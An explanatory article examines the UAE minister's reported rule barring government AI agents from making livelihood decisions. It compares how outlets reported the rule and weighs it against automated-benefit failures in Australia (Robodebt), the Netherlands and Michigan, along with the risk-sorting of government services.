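# The UAE's bar on AI agents making government decisions that affect livelihoods

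## What the minister said and what the government is automating

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government gave itself two years to have half of its federal services and operations run on AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal with little human direction. On 14 October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence, said that no AI agent in government may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood. He also said that AI has to earn trust before anyone gives it broader powers.

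Al Olama did not define "livelihood". The word ordinarily means a person's ability to earn or receive an income, so the rule would seem to cover refusing a work permit or suspending a pension, but not a routine passport renewal. No official text of the rule has appeared, and the public knows of it only through reporters' accounts of spoken remarks.

He made the remarks on a panel called "Trust Test for Agentic AI" (the government's term for AI that works as agents) at the World Economic Forum's Annual Meeting of Global Future Leaders, held in Dubai from 13 to 15 October. According to WAM (2026), the state news agency, Lubna Bouza of Sky News Arabia moderated, and Al Olama spoke alongside Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's digital economy minister, and the investor Yalda Aoukar. The panel also discussed autonomous weapons, data centres, job losses and children's AI companions. The National, an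 Abu Dhabi newspaper, led its report of the session with weapons and did not mention the livelihood rule.

Al Olama has held his post since 2017, when the UAE became the first country to appoint a minister for AI. His portfolio now includes the digital economy and remote work, and the UAE Cabinet's official profile, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, also lists him as director general of the Prime Minister's Office since 2023. These roles put him close to the automation programme, but Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees it, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. Al Olama's remarks are therefore good evidence of how the government is thinking, but weaker evidence of what it has told ministries to do.

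### How the reports differ

Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) opened with a red line under which "no AI agent will be allowed to make decisions" that could affect someone's livelihood. That wording is the journalist's paraphrase, and it is more absolute than the minister's quoted words. He said that the limit holds "especially at this point", since the government does not yet know what the technology can really do, and that human life and livelihood have no "dollar figure value".

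Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* comes closest to giving the rule in Al Olama's own words. "If human livelihood is going to be affected by the agent," he told the panel, "then it's a red line." WAM quoted him slightly differently: "If it affects human life and livelihood, then it is a red line." These may be two versions of the same sentence, or he may have made the point twice.

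Arabic-language coverage reported a more limited position. According to the Dubai daily Al Bayan's account of the session, governments cannot currently give agents full authority over fateful decisions that affect people's lives and opportunities, but can rely on them for low-risk services, such as renewing a passport before the holder asks. Al Bayan led with the condition that AI must deserve trust before it gets wider powers. *Omar Al Olama* (Ibrahim, 2026), published by the news site Emirates 24|7, led with the same condition. *كيف تراقب الإمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), the summary by the moderator's own channel, Sky News Arabia, did not mention a ban. It described a balanced approach that expands the use of agents while maintaining governance and protecting individuals.

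The choice of words would matter a lot in practice. Suppose an agent reads a work permit application and recommends refusal, and an official approves the recommendation after a quick look. Under the Khaleej Times wording, this is probably fine, since the official formally makes the decision. Under the sentence Gulf News quoted, it looks forbidden, because the agent has affected the applicant's livelihood no matter who signs. Under Al Bayan's version, it is clearly acceptable, because an agent that needs a signature does not have full authority. Al Bayan's wording might even allow an agent to grant easy applications by itself and pass doubtful ones to a person.

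The reports also differ on which decisions agents are barred from making. "Livelihood" alone suggests income. Adding "life" would bring in medical decisions, and "opportunities" could include a university place or a scholarship. The reports also disagree about riskier services. Khaleej Times reported that services where an agent would need a higher standard of scrutiny are excluded for now. Gulf News reported that higher-risk services require stricter oversight, which suggests that agents may be allowed to handle them under supervision.

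These news reports are less reliable than a transcript. Gulf News attributed to Al Olama a statement that responsibility rests with the institution that deploys an agent, while WAM attributed nearly the same words to Doumba, so at least one report contains a mistake. A single adverb in any of these accounts is weak evidence of what was said.

Still, the four reports that include the rule agree that an AI agent may not decide alone when the effect on a person is serious. Khaleej Times, Gulf News and Al Bayan also tie the restriction to the present state of the technology, while WAM's quotation has no time limit. The safest reading is that, for now, no government agent has the final say over a decision that could take away someone's income. The stronger claim that agents may play no part in such decisions rests on a very literal reading of one quoted sentence.

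Al Olama's reasons do not settle how long the bar should last. If the problem is that nobody yet knows what agents can do, the bar should loosen as evidence comes in, which fits his remark about earning trust. But he also said that a livelihood is beyond price, and that would remain true however good the software became. He may have meant only that the government will not accept errors in this area in exchange for savings. He appears to have exempted livelihood decisions from his usual economic test. On a Microsoft talk programme, covered by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan in *الإمارات ومايكروسوفت.. شراكة 25 عاماً تقود التحول الذكي*, he called economic feasibility a main factor in choosing where to use agents and said the aim should be to get the highest value from the fewest agents.

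### Why the bar is not a promise about jobs

The bar concerns decisions that the government makes about a person, such as whether she may work or whether she gets a payment. It would not stop a ministry from giving an agent the work of the clerk who used to process passport renewals, even though the clerk would lose his livelihood. Readers of the coverage could easily think that the UAE has promised to protect workers from AI, partly because "livelihood" can also mean a person's job, and Khaleej Times ran its story under a line about millions of workers who fear that automation could replace them.

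When the panel turned to job losses, Al Olama talked about training. He mentioned a programme to teach a million people to be "super prompters", and a requirement that every federal employee complete extensive AI training by August 2027. But Khaleej Times' *خبراء* recounted that he had earlier suggested to the Federal National Council, the country's consultative assembly, that the government offer early retirement to Emiratis near retirement age if AI could do their jobs. In September he said that greater use of AI does not mean removing people from services entirely. His reason, according to Khaleej Times' *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits* (2026), was that customers sometimes value dealing with a human, which concerns good service and does not guarantee any employee's job.

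### What counts as an agent

An AI agent receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through other software, with limited human direction. The National used much the same definition when the government launched its first agents. Fixed-rule automation is older and simpler, and applies rules written in advance instead of choosing its own steps.

Passport renewal shows the difference between a fixed-rule program and an agent. A fixed-rule program might check that the fee has arrived, that the photograph has the right dimensions and that the old passport is close to expiry. It approves the renewal only if every check passes. An agent told to "renew this person's passport" could look up the file, notice that the photograph is out of date, ask the holder for a new one, fill in the form, take the payment and follow up with the department for the result. Nobody needs to have specified those steps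 beforehand, and they might differ for the next applicant.

Mira, the government's planned assistant for the public, is meant to work in roughly this way. It will carry out procedures as well as explain them. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026), it can review a user's details, ask for confirmation, complete the transaction and follow the application to the end, although some procedures may still need the relevant government entity to step in.

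Al Olama drew the same contrast at a government retreat in May. *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026), a summary published by Dubai Protocol, the Dubai ruler's protocol office, reports that he described agentic AI as a move beyond basic task automation towards systems capable of independent thinking, planning and execution. That independence helps explain why he worries about unknown capabilities. When a fixed-rule program refuses an application, an official can find the rule that produced the refusal, but there may be no such rule behind an agent's refusal.

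Al Olama was talking about agents, so on a strict reading the bar does not cover fixed-rule programs. But a fixed-rule program that rejects a permit application over a missing document can damage someone's income just as much as an agent can.

### The federal government and the emirates

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, of which Abu Dhabi and Dubai are the largest. Each emirate has its own government, which runs its own services and AI projects alongside those of the federal ministries. The federal government issues passports and, through the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE), most private-sector work permits. The emirates or their free zones generally issue the trade licences that shops and small companies need to operate.

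Individual emirates are already automating licence renewals, ahead of the federal programme. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey of government AI by the state news agency WAM, includes an Abu Dhabi platform that renews certain licences without a request from the holder. Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, announced in July that it had completed the country's first trade licence renewal by agentic AI.

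Al Olama is a federal minister, the 50% target covers federal services, and he described the "control tower" that logs what agents do as a federal system. The bar is therefore most naturally read as applying to the federal government. Officials have not said whether it also binds Abu Dhabi, Dubai or Ajman, which matters to any trader whose licence depends on an agent in one of those places.

### The 50% target and the first four agents

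Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, did not mention any decisions that agents would be barred from making when he announced the programme in April. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the official text from Dubai Media Office, says the aim is to move half of government sectors and services to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed spoke of models that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". He also said the government would judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopted the new standards, which gives them a reason to automate more and to read any exception narrowly.

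The first agents, which the government launched at the May retreat, were a good deal more modest than that language. Dubai Protocol described four:

- The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services for the state.
- The tax auditing agent helps to verify data and review tax files.
- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the staff who deal with the public.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technical teams to fix faults.

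All four agents mainly assist government employees. The tax agent comes closest to what the bar prohibits, since an audit can cost a business money, but its description covers checking and review and doesn't mention issuing penalties. Based on these descriptions, the government would not have had to withdraw any of the four in October to comply with the bar.

Al Olama's October statement narrows the April language by ruling out autonomous decisions over livelihoods, which the April text had left open. Agents can still carry out procedures and make decisions where a mistake does little harm. Al Olama told the panel that officials had already set aside about 30% of services as too risky to consider. The programme could still meet its 50% target from the services that remain.

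The wording softened again in November, when the Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI. The target reported in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) is now to move half of government operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI". "Supported by" is weaker than "autonomous execution and decision-making". The change would be consistent with a decision to keep officials in charge of serious cases, but it could equally be a translator's choice. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026), an English-language report of the same meeting, described the whole strategy as one for "assistive AI".

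WAM's summary of the strategy lists targets for training 80,000 federal employees, halving the time government operations take and improving the accuracy of government output by 90%. It does not mention a limit on AI agents making decisions that affect livelihoods. Mira is due to open to the public from March 2027, and its first tasks will include issuing and renewing work permits, according to The National.

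## What happened when other governments automated decisions about income

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh (2026) called the UAE's April plan "reckless" in an article for the commentary service Project Syndicate. Gabriela Ramos oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh is a former minister of digital transformation in Slovenia. The plan had no stated exceptions when they wrote, about six months before Al Olama announced the bar.

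They argue that governments have already handed decisions about income to software, with terrible results, and that AI agents would make three risks worse. First, an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake harms one person. Second, each of an agent's steps builds on the one before, and nobody can reconstruct the chain once the harm appears. Third, they think automation makes citizens prove their innocence when the state should have to justify its actions.

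The article is an opinion piece without references, so the history it recounts needs checking. Its Australian figures largely match court rulings, but its account of the Netherlands is less precise. It does not mention Michigan, which reviewed its software's decisions and published an error rate.

### Robodebt in Australia

The Australian government ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each two-week period, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker, sometimes only as a total for the year. Robodebt compared the employers' figures with the earnings that recipients had reported to Centrelink.

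Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court ruling that approved a first settlement with the victims, set out how the software worked:

1. It divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period.
2. It compared each of those averages with what the person had reported for that fortnight.
3. If the averages pointed to an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures.
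4. If the person did not reply, or sent too little evidence, it treated the average as real income and issued a debt.

The government could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, and add a penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and the software spreads that over 26 fortnights. She then appears to have earned A$500 in each fortnight for which she reported no income, and she gets a bill to repay benefits.

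Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. According to the overview of the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), officials got the proposal through Cabinet by leaving averaging out of the document. They expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

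Officials had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but staff used to check each case they pursued. Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, found in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that matching produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year and that staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to supply pay records. Under Robodebt the department planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. It stopped asking employers for pay records and left recipients to get them.

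Many of them could not do it. The letters sometimes concerned jobs from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots had made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, the department's figures showed that averages had been used for 76% of the people in the online system, or 99,404 recipients.

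Glenn described one of them, a student he called Ms C, who had worked casually for several employers. The online system calculated that she owed A$4,386. She asked for a reassessment, but a debt collector demanded immediate payment while she was waiting. When an officer recalculated the debt by hand, it came to A$508. By then she had lost her job, which she blamed on the stress.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a second Federal Court ruling. No single error rate describes the scheme well. The 20% that critics often quoted was the share of cases that ended in no debt after contact with the recipient, and Glenn found a similar share under the old manual process. Every debt based only on averaging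 was legally invalid, although some of the people charged had been overpaid, often by a different amount than the government claimed.

Glenn also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This finding gives little assurance, because the system calculated debts without the information it needed. Ministers later cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound.

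By the end of May 2017, members of the appeals tribunal had rejected the scheme's use of averaging in about 29 decisions. The department corrected those debts but continued the scheme, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. The government conceded only in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court. The royal commission thought the unfairness had been plain by early 2017. According to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), about four in five of the scheme's reviews came after that.

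Australia is still paying compensation for Robodebt. In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of refunds and an earlier A$112 million. It includes a category for people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death. About 125,000 victims are due compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

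Robodebt is strong evidence for two of the risks that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe, scale and the reversed burden of proof. It is weaker evidence for opacity as they use the term, because the averaging rule can be explained in one sentence. People could not understand their debts mainly because the notices did not explain them, which a government can fix without changing its software.

Human involvement did not fix the rule either. For the first year, before the online system existed, staff applied the same approach by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies. People who responded spoke to an officer who could use some judgement, but when someone didn't respond, the department still relied on the employer's figures.

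### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a childcare benefit, wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters. To help decide whom to investigate, it used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators, whether an applicant was a Dutch national, was discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials received no explanation of why the model had given a file a high score.

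A high score cost a family money only when officials acted on it. They stopped payments and could demand the whole year's benefit back for even a minor fault, such as a missing document. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), condemned it and blamed legislators and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Many families came under suspicion without any score, because investigators had targeted the agency that arranged their childcare. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

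Ramos and Stojmenova Duh summarize this as a self-learning system wrongly accusing roughly 35,000 families in 2021. The government fell that year, but most of the accusations were much older. They also report that more than 2,000 children from affected families went into state care, but that count does not show how many were placed there because of the debts. The number of families also can't be used to calculate the model's error rate, because officials identified many of them in other ways.

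The Dutch case suggests that a risk score is dangerous when officials do not know what it is based on and the penalty for a small mistake is enormous. Officials were involved throughout, so the case is poor evidence that an algorithm alone ruined families. For the same reason, a rule that only required a human to make the final decision would not have prevented the scandal.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

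In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The software decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. The state hoped to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

For almost two years, Michigan's MiDAS software made fraud findings without active human oversight. A class-action lawsuit alleged that it sent out questions and then made its own findings of improper payment. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* described internal records of a major fault in importing data, so the software often accused people without all the information it needed. The state fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars.

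MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state later reviewed some of them, it found the software had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that this rate applied to decisions the computer had made. If the agency reviewed the most doubtful cases first, 93% would overstate the overall error rate, but the true rate would still have to be very high. Estimates of how many people the state wrongly accused range from "at least 20,000" in Government Technology to about 40,000 in the Ford School's account. The lower number may count only the errors the first review found.

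Michigan's state auditor found that appeals upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases, which Open Minds presented as a 92% error rate in *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure is weaker evidence about the findings that nobody contested.

Appealing was difficult. The auditor found that the agency had not given people adequate notice of the accusation, so some could not appeal in time. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). It was already growing before MiDAS started, so the software does not explain all of it. But software can produce accusations much faster than judges can hear appeals, and a right of appeal that works for a few hundred disputed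 decisions may be of little use when there are tens of thousands.

The agency said employees would double-check the findings starting in autumn 2015, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017, and victims won a US$20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years, by the Ford School's count. The agency has since replaced MiDAS, according to Metro Times.

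### Which of these failures an AI agent could repeat

None of these systems was an AI agent of today's kind. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission described Robodebt as an "extremely rigid" set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions. MiDAS also followed rules. The Dutch model learned from earlier cases, but it produced a score, and officials decided what to do next. If the UAE's bar covers only agents, it would not have stopped any of the three.

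Some of the failures came from that rigidity, and an agent might avoid them. An agent given the file of the woman who lost her job halfway through the year could notice when her wages stopped, ask her employer for the dates and close the case. Australian compliance officers used to do roughly this. The department stopped mainly because investigating every case this way cost too much, and a careful agent could make it affordable again.

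An agent's mistakes could be harder to correct, though. Robodebt applied the same faulty rule to everyone, so once the government admitted the fault, it could work out which debts to cancel and whom to repay. An agent might misread a payslip in one case and overlook a letter in the next, and finding the first mistake would not reveal the second. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's argument about opacity is more convincing as a forecast about agents than as a description of the older scandals.

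The risk from scale is almost the same with AI agents. Robodebt went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot, and an agent that handles a whole category of cases could spread an error just as quickly. Weak review and slow appeals are risks with agents too, because they depend on how a government staffs its offices and tribunals and hardly at all on the type of software.

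Australian officials were under pressure to meet a savings target, and the royal commission found that some went to great lengths to oblige ministers. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh object to the UAE's plan to judge ministries by how quickly they adopt AI. The Australian experience suggests they are right, since officials under that kind of pressure may not look hard for faults.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses his residency because software cannot read his employer's filings. That could happen, but all three scandals concerned benefits, and the burden of proof works differently for permits. Someone who applies for a permit normally has to show that he qualifies, whether a person or software decides. The burden shifts to the state when it takes back something it has already given, as the governments of Australia and Michigan did. The three scandals are therefore a better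 guide to cancelled permits and suspended pensions than to first applications.

### What it costs to keep humans deciding

Human officials also make mistakes and disagree with each other. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project for unemployed workers in Michigan, criticised MiDAS but thought that replacing human adjudicators could be good in itself, because computers are cheaper, more efficient and more consistent. Michigan Public (2015) reported his view while the system was still running.

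In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) compared the decisions of American disability examiners who receive cases more or less at random. They estimated that about 23% of applicants could have received a different initial decision from a different examiner. Software that treats identical files identically would remove this variation. An AI agent is less certain to do so, because it chooses its own steps and may choose different ones for the same file.

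A slow decision can also hurt applicants, even when it is correct. People applying to the same benefit programme generally have to stay out of substantial work until they get a decision. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) found that about two extra months of processing reduced applicants' annual earnings by around 5% in the long run.

Michigan also had delays after the MiDAS scandal. An audit found that in December 2022 the agency had not paid claims in nearly 80% of about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news service run by the Mackinac Center. Human review was not the only cause, since some of those claims were surely fraudulent and the pandemic had overwhelmed the agency. But waiting months for a decision affects an honest claimant much as a refusal would.

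Automation can also reach people whom officials would miss. During the pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of them. With the charity GiveDirectly, it used machine learning on mobile-phone records to estimate who was poor, and paid people through their phones. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) calculated that this method wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer people than the geographic methods the government was considering. A complete register would have done better, but poor families needed the money before one could be built.

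The strength of this argument in the UAE depends on how long people wait there now. If a ministry already issues most permits within days, an agent can save applicants little time, and the case for taking risks with their income is weaker.

### Refusals, approvals and repayment

Based on these three cases, Al Olama's rule could be limited to adverse decisions, meaning those that refuse, reduce or take back something, but it should also cover fixed-rule programs. The worst harm came from adverse decisions made in large numbers with little chance to object, and nothing in the cases counts against letting software approve a straightforward application. Fixed-rule programs did most of the damage, and they can do so again in a government that has banned only agents.

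Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended safeguards for automated decisions rather than a ban. It called for a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of how the decisions work, access for outside experts to the underlying rules, and a body with the power to audit such systems. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and committed to a legal framework for automated decisions.

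There are still reasons to start with a total ban, which is easy to state and leaves officials less room to argue their way around it. Favorable decisions are also harder to separate from unfavorable ones than they seem. In Togo, every decision to pay one person from a limited budget left less for someone else. If an agent approves easy applications in minutes and sends the rest to an overworked official, it has not refused anyone, but the people still waiting may lose wages. A temporary ban would give the government time to find out how often this happens.

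An automated decision in someone's favour can still harm them if the government later reverses it. Everyone the government pursued under Robodebt had first received a payment that Centrelink had approved. If an agent approved a benefit by mistake and the ministry demanded the money back three years later, the recipient would be in much the same position as Ms C, searching for old payslips to defend income she had already spent. Automatic approval is safe for her only if the government absorbs the cost of its own mistakes, or at least has an official examine the case before asking for repayment.

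## How the UAE sorts services by the risk of error

Al Olama told the October panel that officials had mapped all government services and looked at how much harm a wrong decision in each could do. They found "some sort of tolerance" for AI in about 70% of the services. In the other 30%, the risk of a mistake was higher than the government would accept, "so we're not even looking at them", Gulf News quoted him as saying.

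His example of a suitable task is renewing a passport before the holder asks. The old passport is still valid at that point, so if the agent makes a mistake, there may be months to fix it before it disrupts anyone's travel. The government also has less to decide than it does with a first passport, because it has already established who the holder is.

Sending a valid passport to an impostor would be much worse than sending one late, so calling passport renewals low-risk presumably assumes that other checks would catch the impostor.

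### What the government has published

The government does not appear to have published a list of the services in each group, its method for sorting them, or the level of risk it will tolerate. Outsiders therefore can't check whether work permits, for example, fall in the 70% or the 30%.

The UAE government has said more about how ministries should choose what to automate first, and those criteria are mostly about benefits. Zawya's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* describes a June meeting where officials discussed them. The criteria included the number of transactions, the number and nature of the people served, how clearly the procedure is documented, whether the data are up to date, and the expected effect on quality, cost and customer satisfaction, but not the harm a wrong decision could cause.

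Some of these criteria bear on risk, since an agent is less likely to make mistakes when the procedure is clear and the data are current. But a large number of transactions counts in favour of automating a service, even though it means that a small error rate produces many errors.

In August the national committee for agentic AI issued an operating framework with criteria for setting priorities, and an introductory guide with criteria for classifying systems. Al Bayan reported on both documents but didn't give the criteria. The classification seems to be based on the type of technology, such as whether a system uses one agent or several, and Al Bayan's report doesn't mention sorting services by risk.

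A separate guide covers service design. According to Al Bayan, it tells ministries to get the user's consent before an agent acts, hand difficult cases to an employee, and let people correct or contest the result. These measures would limit the damage from a mistake, but they don't identify services that agents shouldn't handle. An older federal guide to adopting AI, on the website of the UAE Ministry of Justice, has a chapter on risk management.

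The World Economic Forum's framework is easy to confuse with the UAE's mapping because it covers 70 government functions, a number unrelated to Al Olama's 70%. According to Al Jundi's *World Economic Forum Highlights UAE Model for Agentic AI in Government Transformation*, the framework rates each function mainly on how much agents could do and how hard they would be to introduce.

### What a test of risk has to weigh

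The simplest measure of risk is the number of cases a service handles, multiplied by its error rate and by the average harm per error. The table applies this measure to two services, using invented figures.

| | Passport renewal | Monthly income payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Errors per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| What an error does | Passport arrives two weeks late | Payment stops for two months |
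| Average loss per error | Dh200 | Dh10,000 |
| Total loss | Dh200,000 | Dh10 million |

The agent is equally accurate in both services, but its mistakes do 50 times as much damage in the income service. To keep losses there as low as in the passport service, it could make only 20 errors per million cases, or 0.002%. A single accuracy standard for all agents would therefore be too strict for passports or too lax for income.

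How long an error lasts depends on whether anyone notices it. Someone whose income stops will notice quickly, though he may not know why or whom to ask. Someone who receives slightly too little each month may never find out. Errors in a person's favour can last even longer, since he has little reason to report them.

The risk also depends on whether the damage can be undone. The ministry in the example could pay back the Dh10,000, but that would not help a family that had already lost its flat. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe a harder case in *Beware of Government by AI*. Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms to assess how much home care disabled people needed, and some people lost 20–50% of their care overnight. Courts eventually stopped the systems, but they could not restore the care people had already missed.

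IMDA, Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, has published some factors for judging the risk of an agent's actions, such as the range of actions it can take, how reversible they are, and how autonomous the agent is. These factors are useful because a ministry can change all of them. For example, it could let an agent renew a work permit two months early and keep the old permit valid until an official has settled any dispute. A mistake would then do the worker much less harm, even if the agent were no more accurate.

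An average error rate also doesn't show whom the errors affect. An appeals office can manage a thousand mistakes scattered across a year and a whole population. If a faulty update instead produces all thousand in one morning, all affecting workers whose names the software transliterates badly from Arabic, the office may face a backlog like Michigan's. The error rate for the year is still 0.1%, even though all the errors affect one group. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC calls bias a particular concern in multilingual populations like the UAE's.

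Sorting whole services by risk may be too crude. ORF Middle East's *Roundtable roundup agentic AI for government services* reports on a closed-door discussion the think tank held about AI agents in Gulf governments. Participants thought licence renewals, parking and permit applications were good places to start, and that people should remain central to decisions about immigration and welfare. A foreigner's application for a work permit could fit either group, because the government handles many such applications routinely, but the outcome determines whether the person may earn a living in the country.

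The same problem apparently went unnoticed when ministers presented Mira in November. Khaleej Times' *From passports to grades to doctor visits, Mira will handle it all* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a father asked Mira to check his family's passports before a trip. Mira filed a renewal for one child, renewed the father's identity card and issued a residency visa for the family's driver. The father could treat all of this as household paperwork, but the driver presumably needs his visa to keep his job.

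Sorting decisions rather than services would be more precise. Ranjan suggests that governments establish which decisions software can make alone, which need human review and which people must lead. Under such a scheme, an agent might approve the driver's visa but have to pass any refusal to an official. This would take much more work than labelling services, because a single service can contain dozens of decisions.

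### Whether agents can run half of government and avoid the risky 30%

If both of Al Olama's percentages count the same services, then out of every 100 services, 70 can tolerate AI and the government needs agents in 50. It could meet that target by using agents in about 71% of the tolerant group. If more than 20 of the 70 turned out to be impractical, perhaps because their records are disorganized, the government would have to miss its target or reconsider the 30 it had set aside.

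Al Olama said the target came from the mapping: "That's why we said 50". The timing makes this hard to accept in full. Sheikh Mohammed announced the target in April, but mapping out services was still one of the aims of the June workshop, according to Zawya. Officials may well have done a rougher survey before April.

The two percentages probably don't count the same things. Reporters described the mapping as covering services, while the UAE Government (2026) applies the 50% to "sectors, services and operations", and many operations don't involve the public. The June workshop picked out areas such as human resources, procurement, internal audit and building maintenance. Suppose a government has 100 public services and 300 internal operations (again, these numbers are invented). It could reach 50%, or 200 of the 400, without using an agent in any public service.

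This may also explain why some offices have set themselves targets above 70%, the figure for the government as a whole. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75% of its operations, services and specialised functions, and the Presidential Court 75% of its services. Offices that mainly coordinate other parts of government may do relatively little that could directly hurt a member of the public.

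The phrase "some use of AI", which Khaleej Times used for the 70%, is also broad enough to include an agent that summarises a file for an official who then makes the decision. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the UAE company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted or AI-enabled services. He thought concerns about trust and accountability would still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. If the target counts AI-assisted services, the government could reach it and keep the bar on livelihood decisions with little difficulty.

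The plans for Mira seem to conflict with the exclusion of the 30%. According to Khaleej Times, officials say that all government services will be on the platform before the end of 2027, which should include the services that Al Olama said the government is not even looking at. The most likely explanation is that Mira will submit applications for those services and officials will decide them. Gulf News' *Meet Mira* describes a demonstration in which Mira submitted passport renewals and gave the user reference numbers, which suggests that approval was a separate step. If this explanation is right, agents will soon handle paperwork in every service, and the sorting determines only where they may also make the decision.

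### Whether a very accurate agent could cross the red line

A risk tolerance is a threshold, so an agent that makes too many mistakes this year might make few enough next year for its service to move into the tolerant group. Several of Al Olama's remarks fit this reading. Sky News Arabia reported that the government will start with the least sensitive areas before moving to more complex functions. He also compared agents' permissions to those in banks, where different transactions need different levels of authority. A bank can raise an employee's limit once she has proved reliable.

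His remark that a livelihood has no "dollar figure value" sounds more like a prohibition. If no saving can justify wrongly taking away someone's income, it may seem that no error rate above zero is low enough. In WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), he says that deploying AI is about more than productivity or savings immediately before he draws the red line.

But officials make mistakes too, so a standard of zero errors would also rule them out. Al Olama seems to have recognized this problem, since Al Bayan reports that he asked whether we trust humans before asking whether we trust AI. If livelihoods are priceless, the government should want as few wrongful losses of income as possible, whether officials or agents cause them. That could one day be a reason to use an agent.

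Suppose officials decide a million income cases a year and get 1,000 wrong. A cheap agent would get 1,200 wrong but save Dh50 million, while an accurate agent would get only 10 wrong. These numbers are invented too, and they assume that every error wrongly takes away someone's income. A government that tolerates up to 1,500 errors could use either agent, but a flat prohibition would rule out both. Each year under the prohibition, 990 people would lose income that they would have kept under the accurate agent.

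The government could also take a position in between, ignoring savings and comparing only the harm to people, which would fit both of Al Olama's remarks. It would then reject the cheap agent and accept the accurate one. This is probably the most sensible version of the rule, although nothing in his reported remarks shows that he had it in mind.

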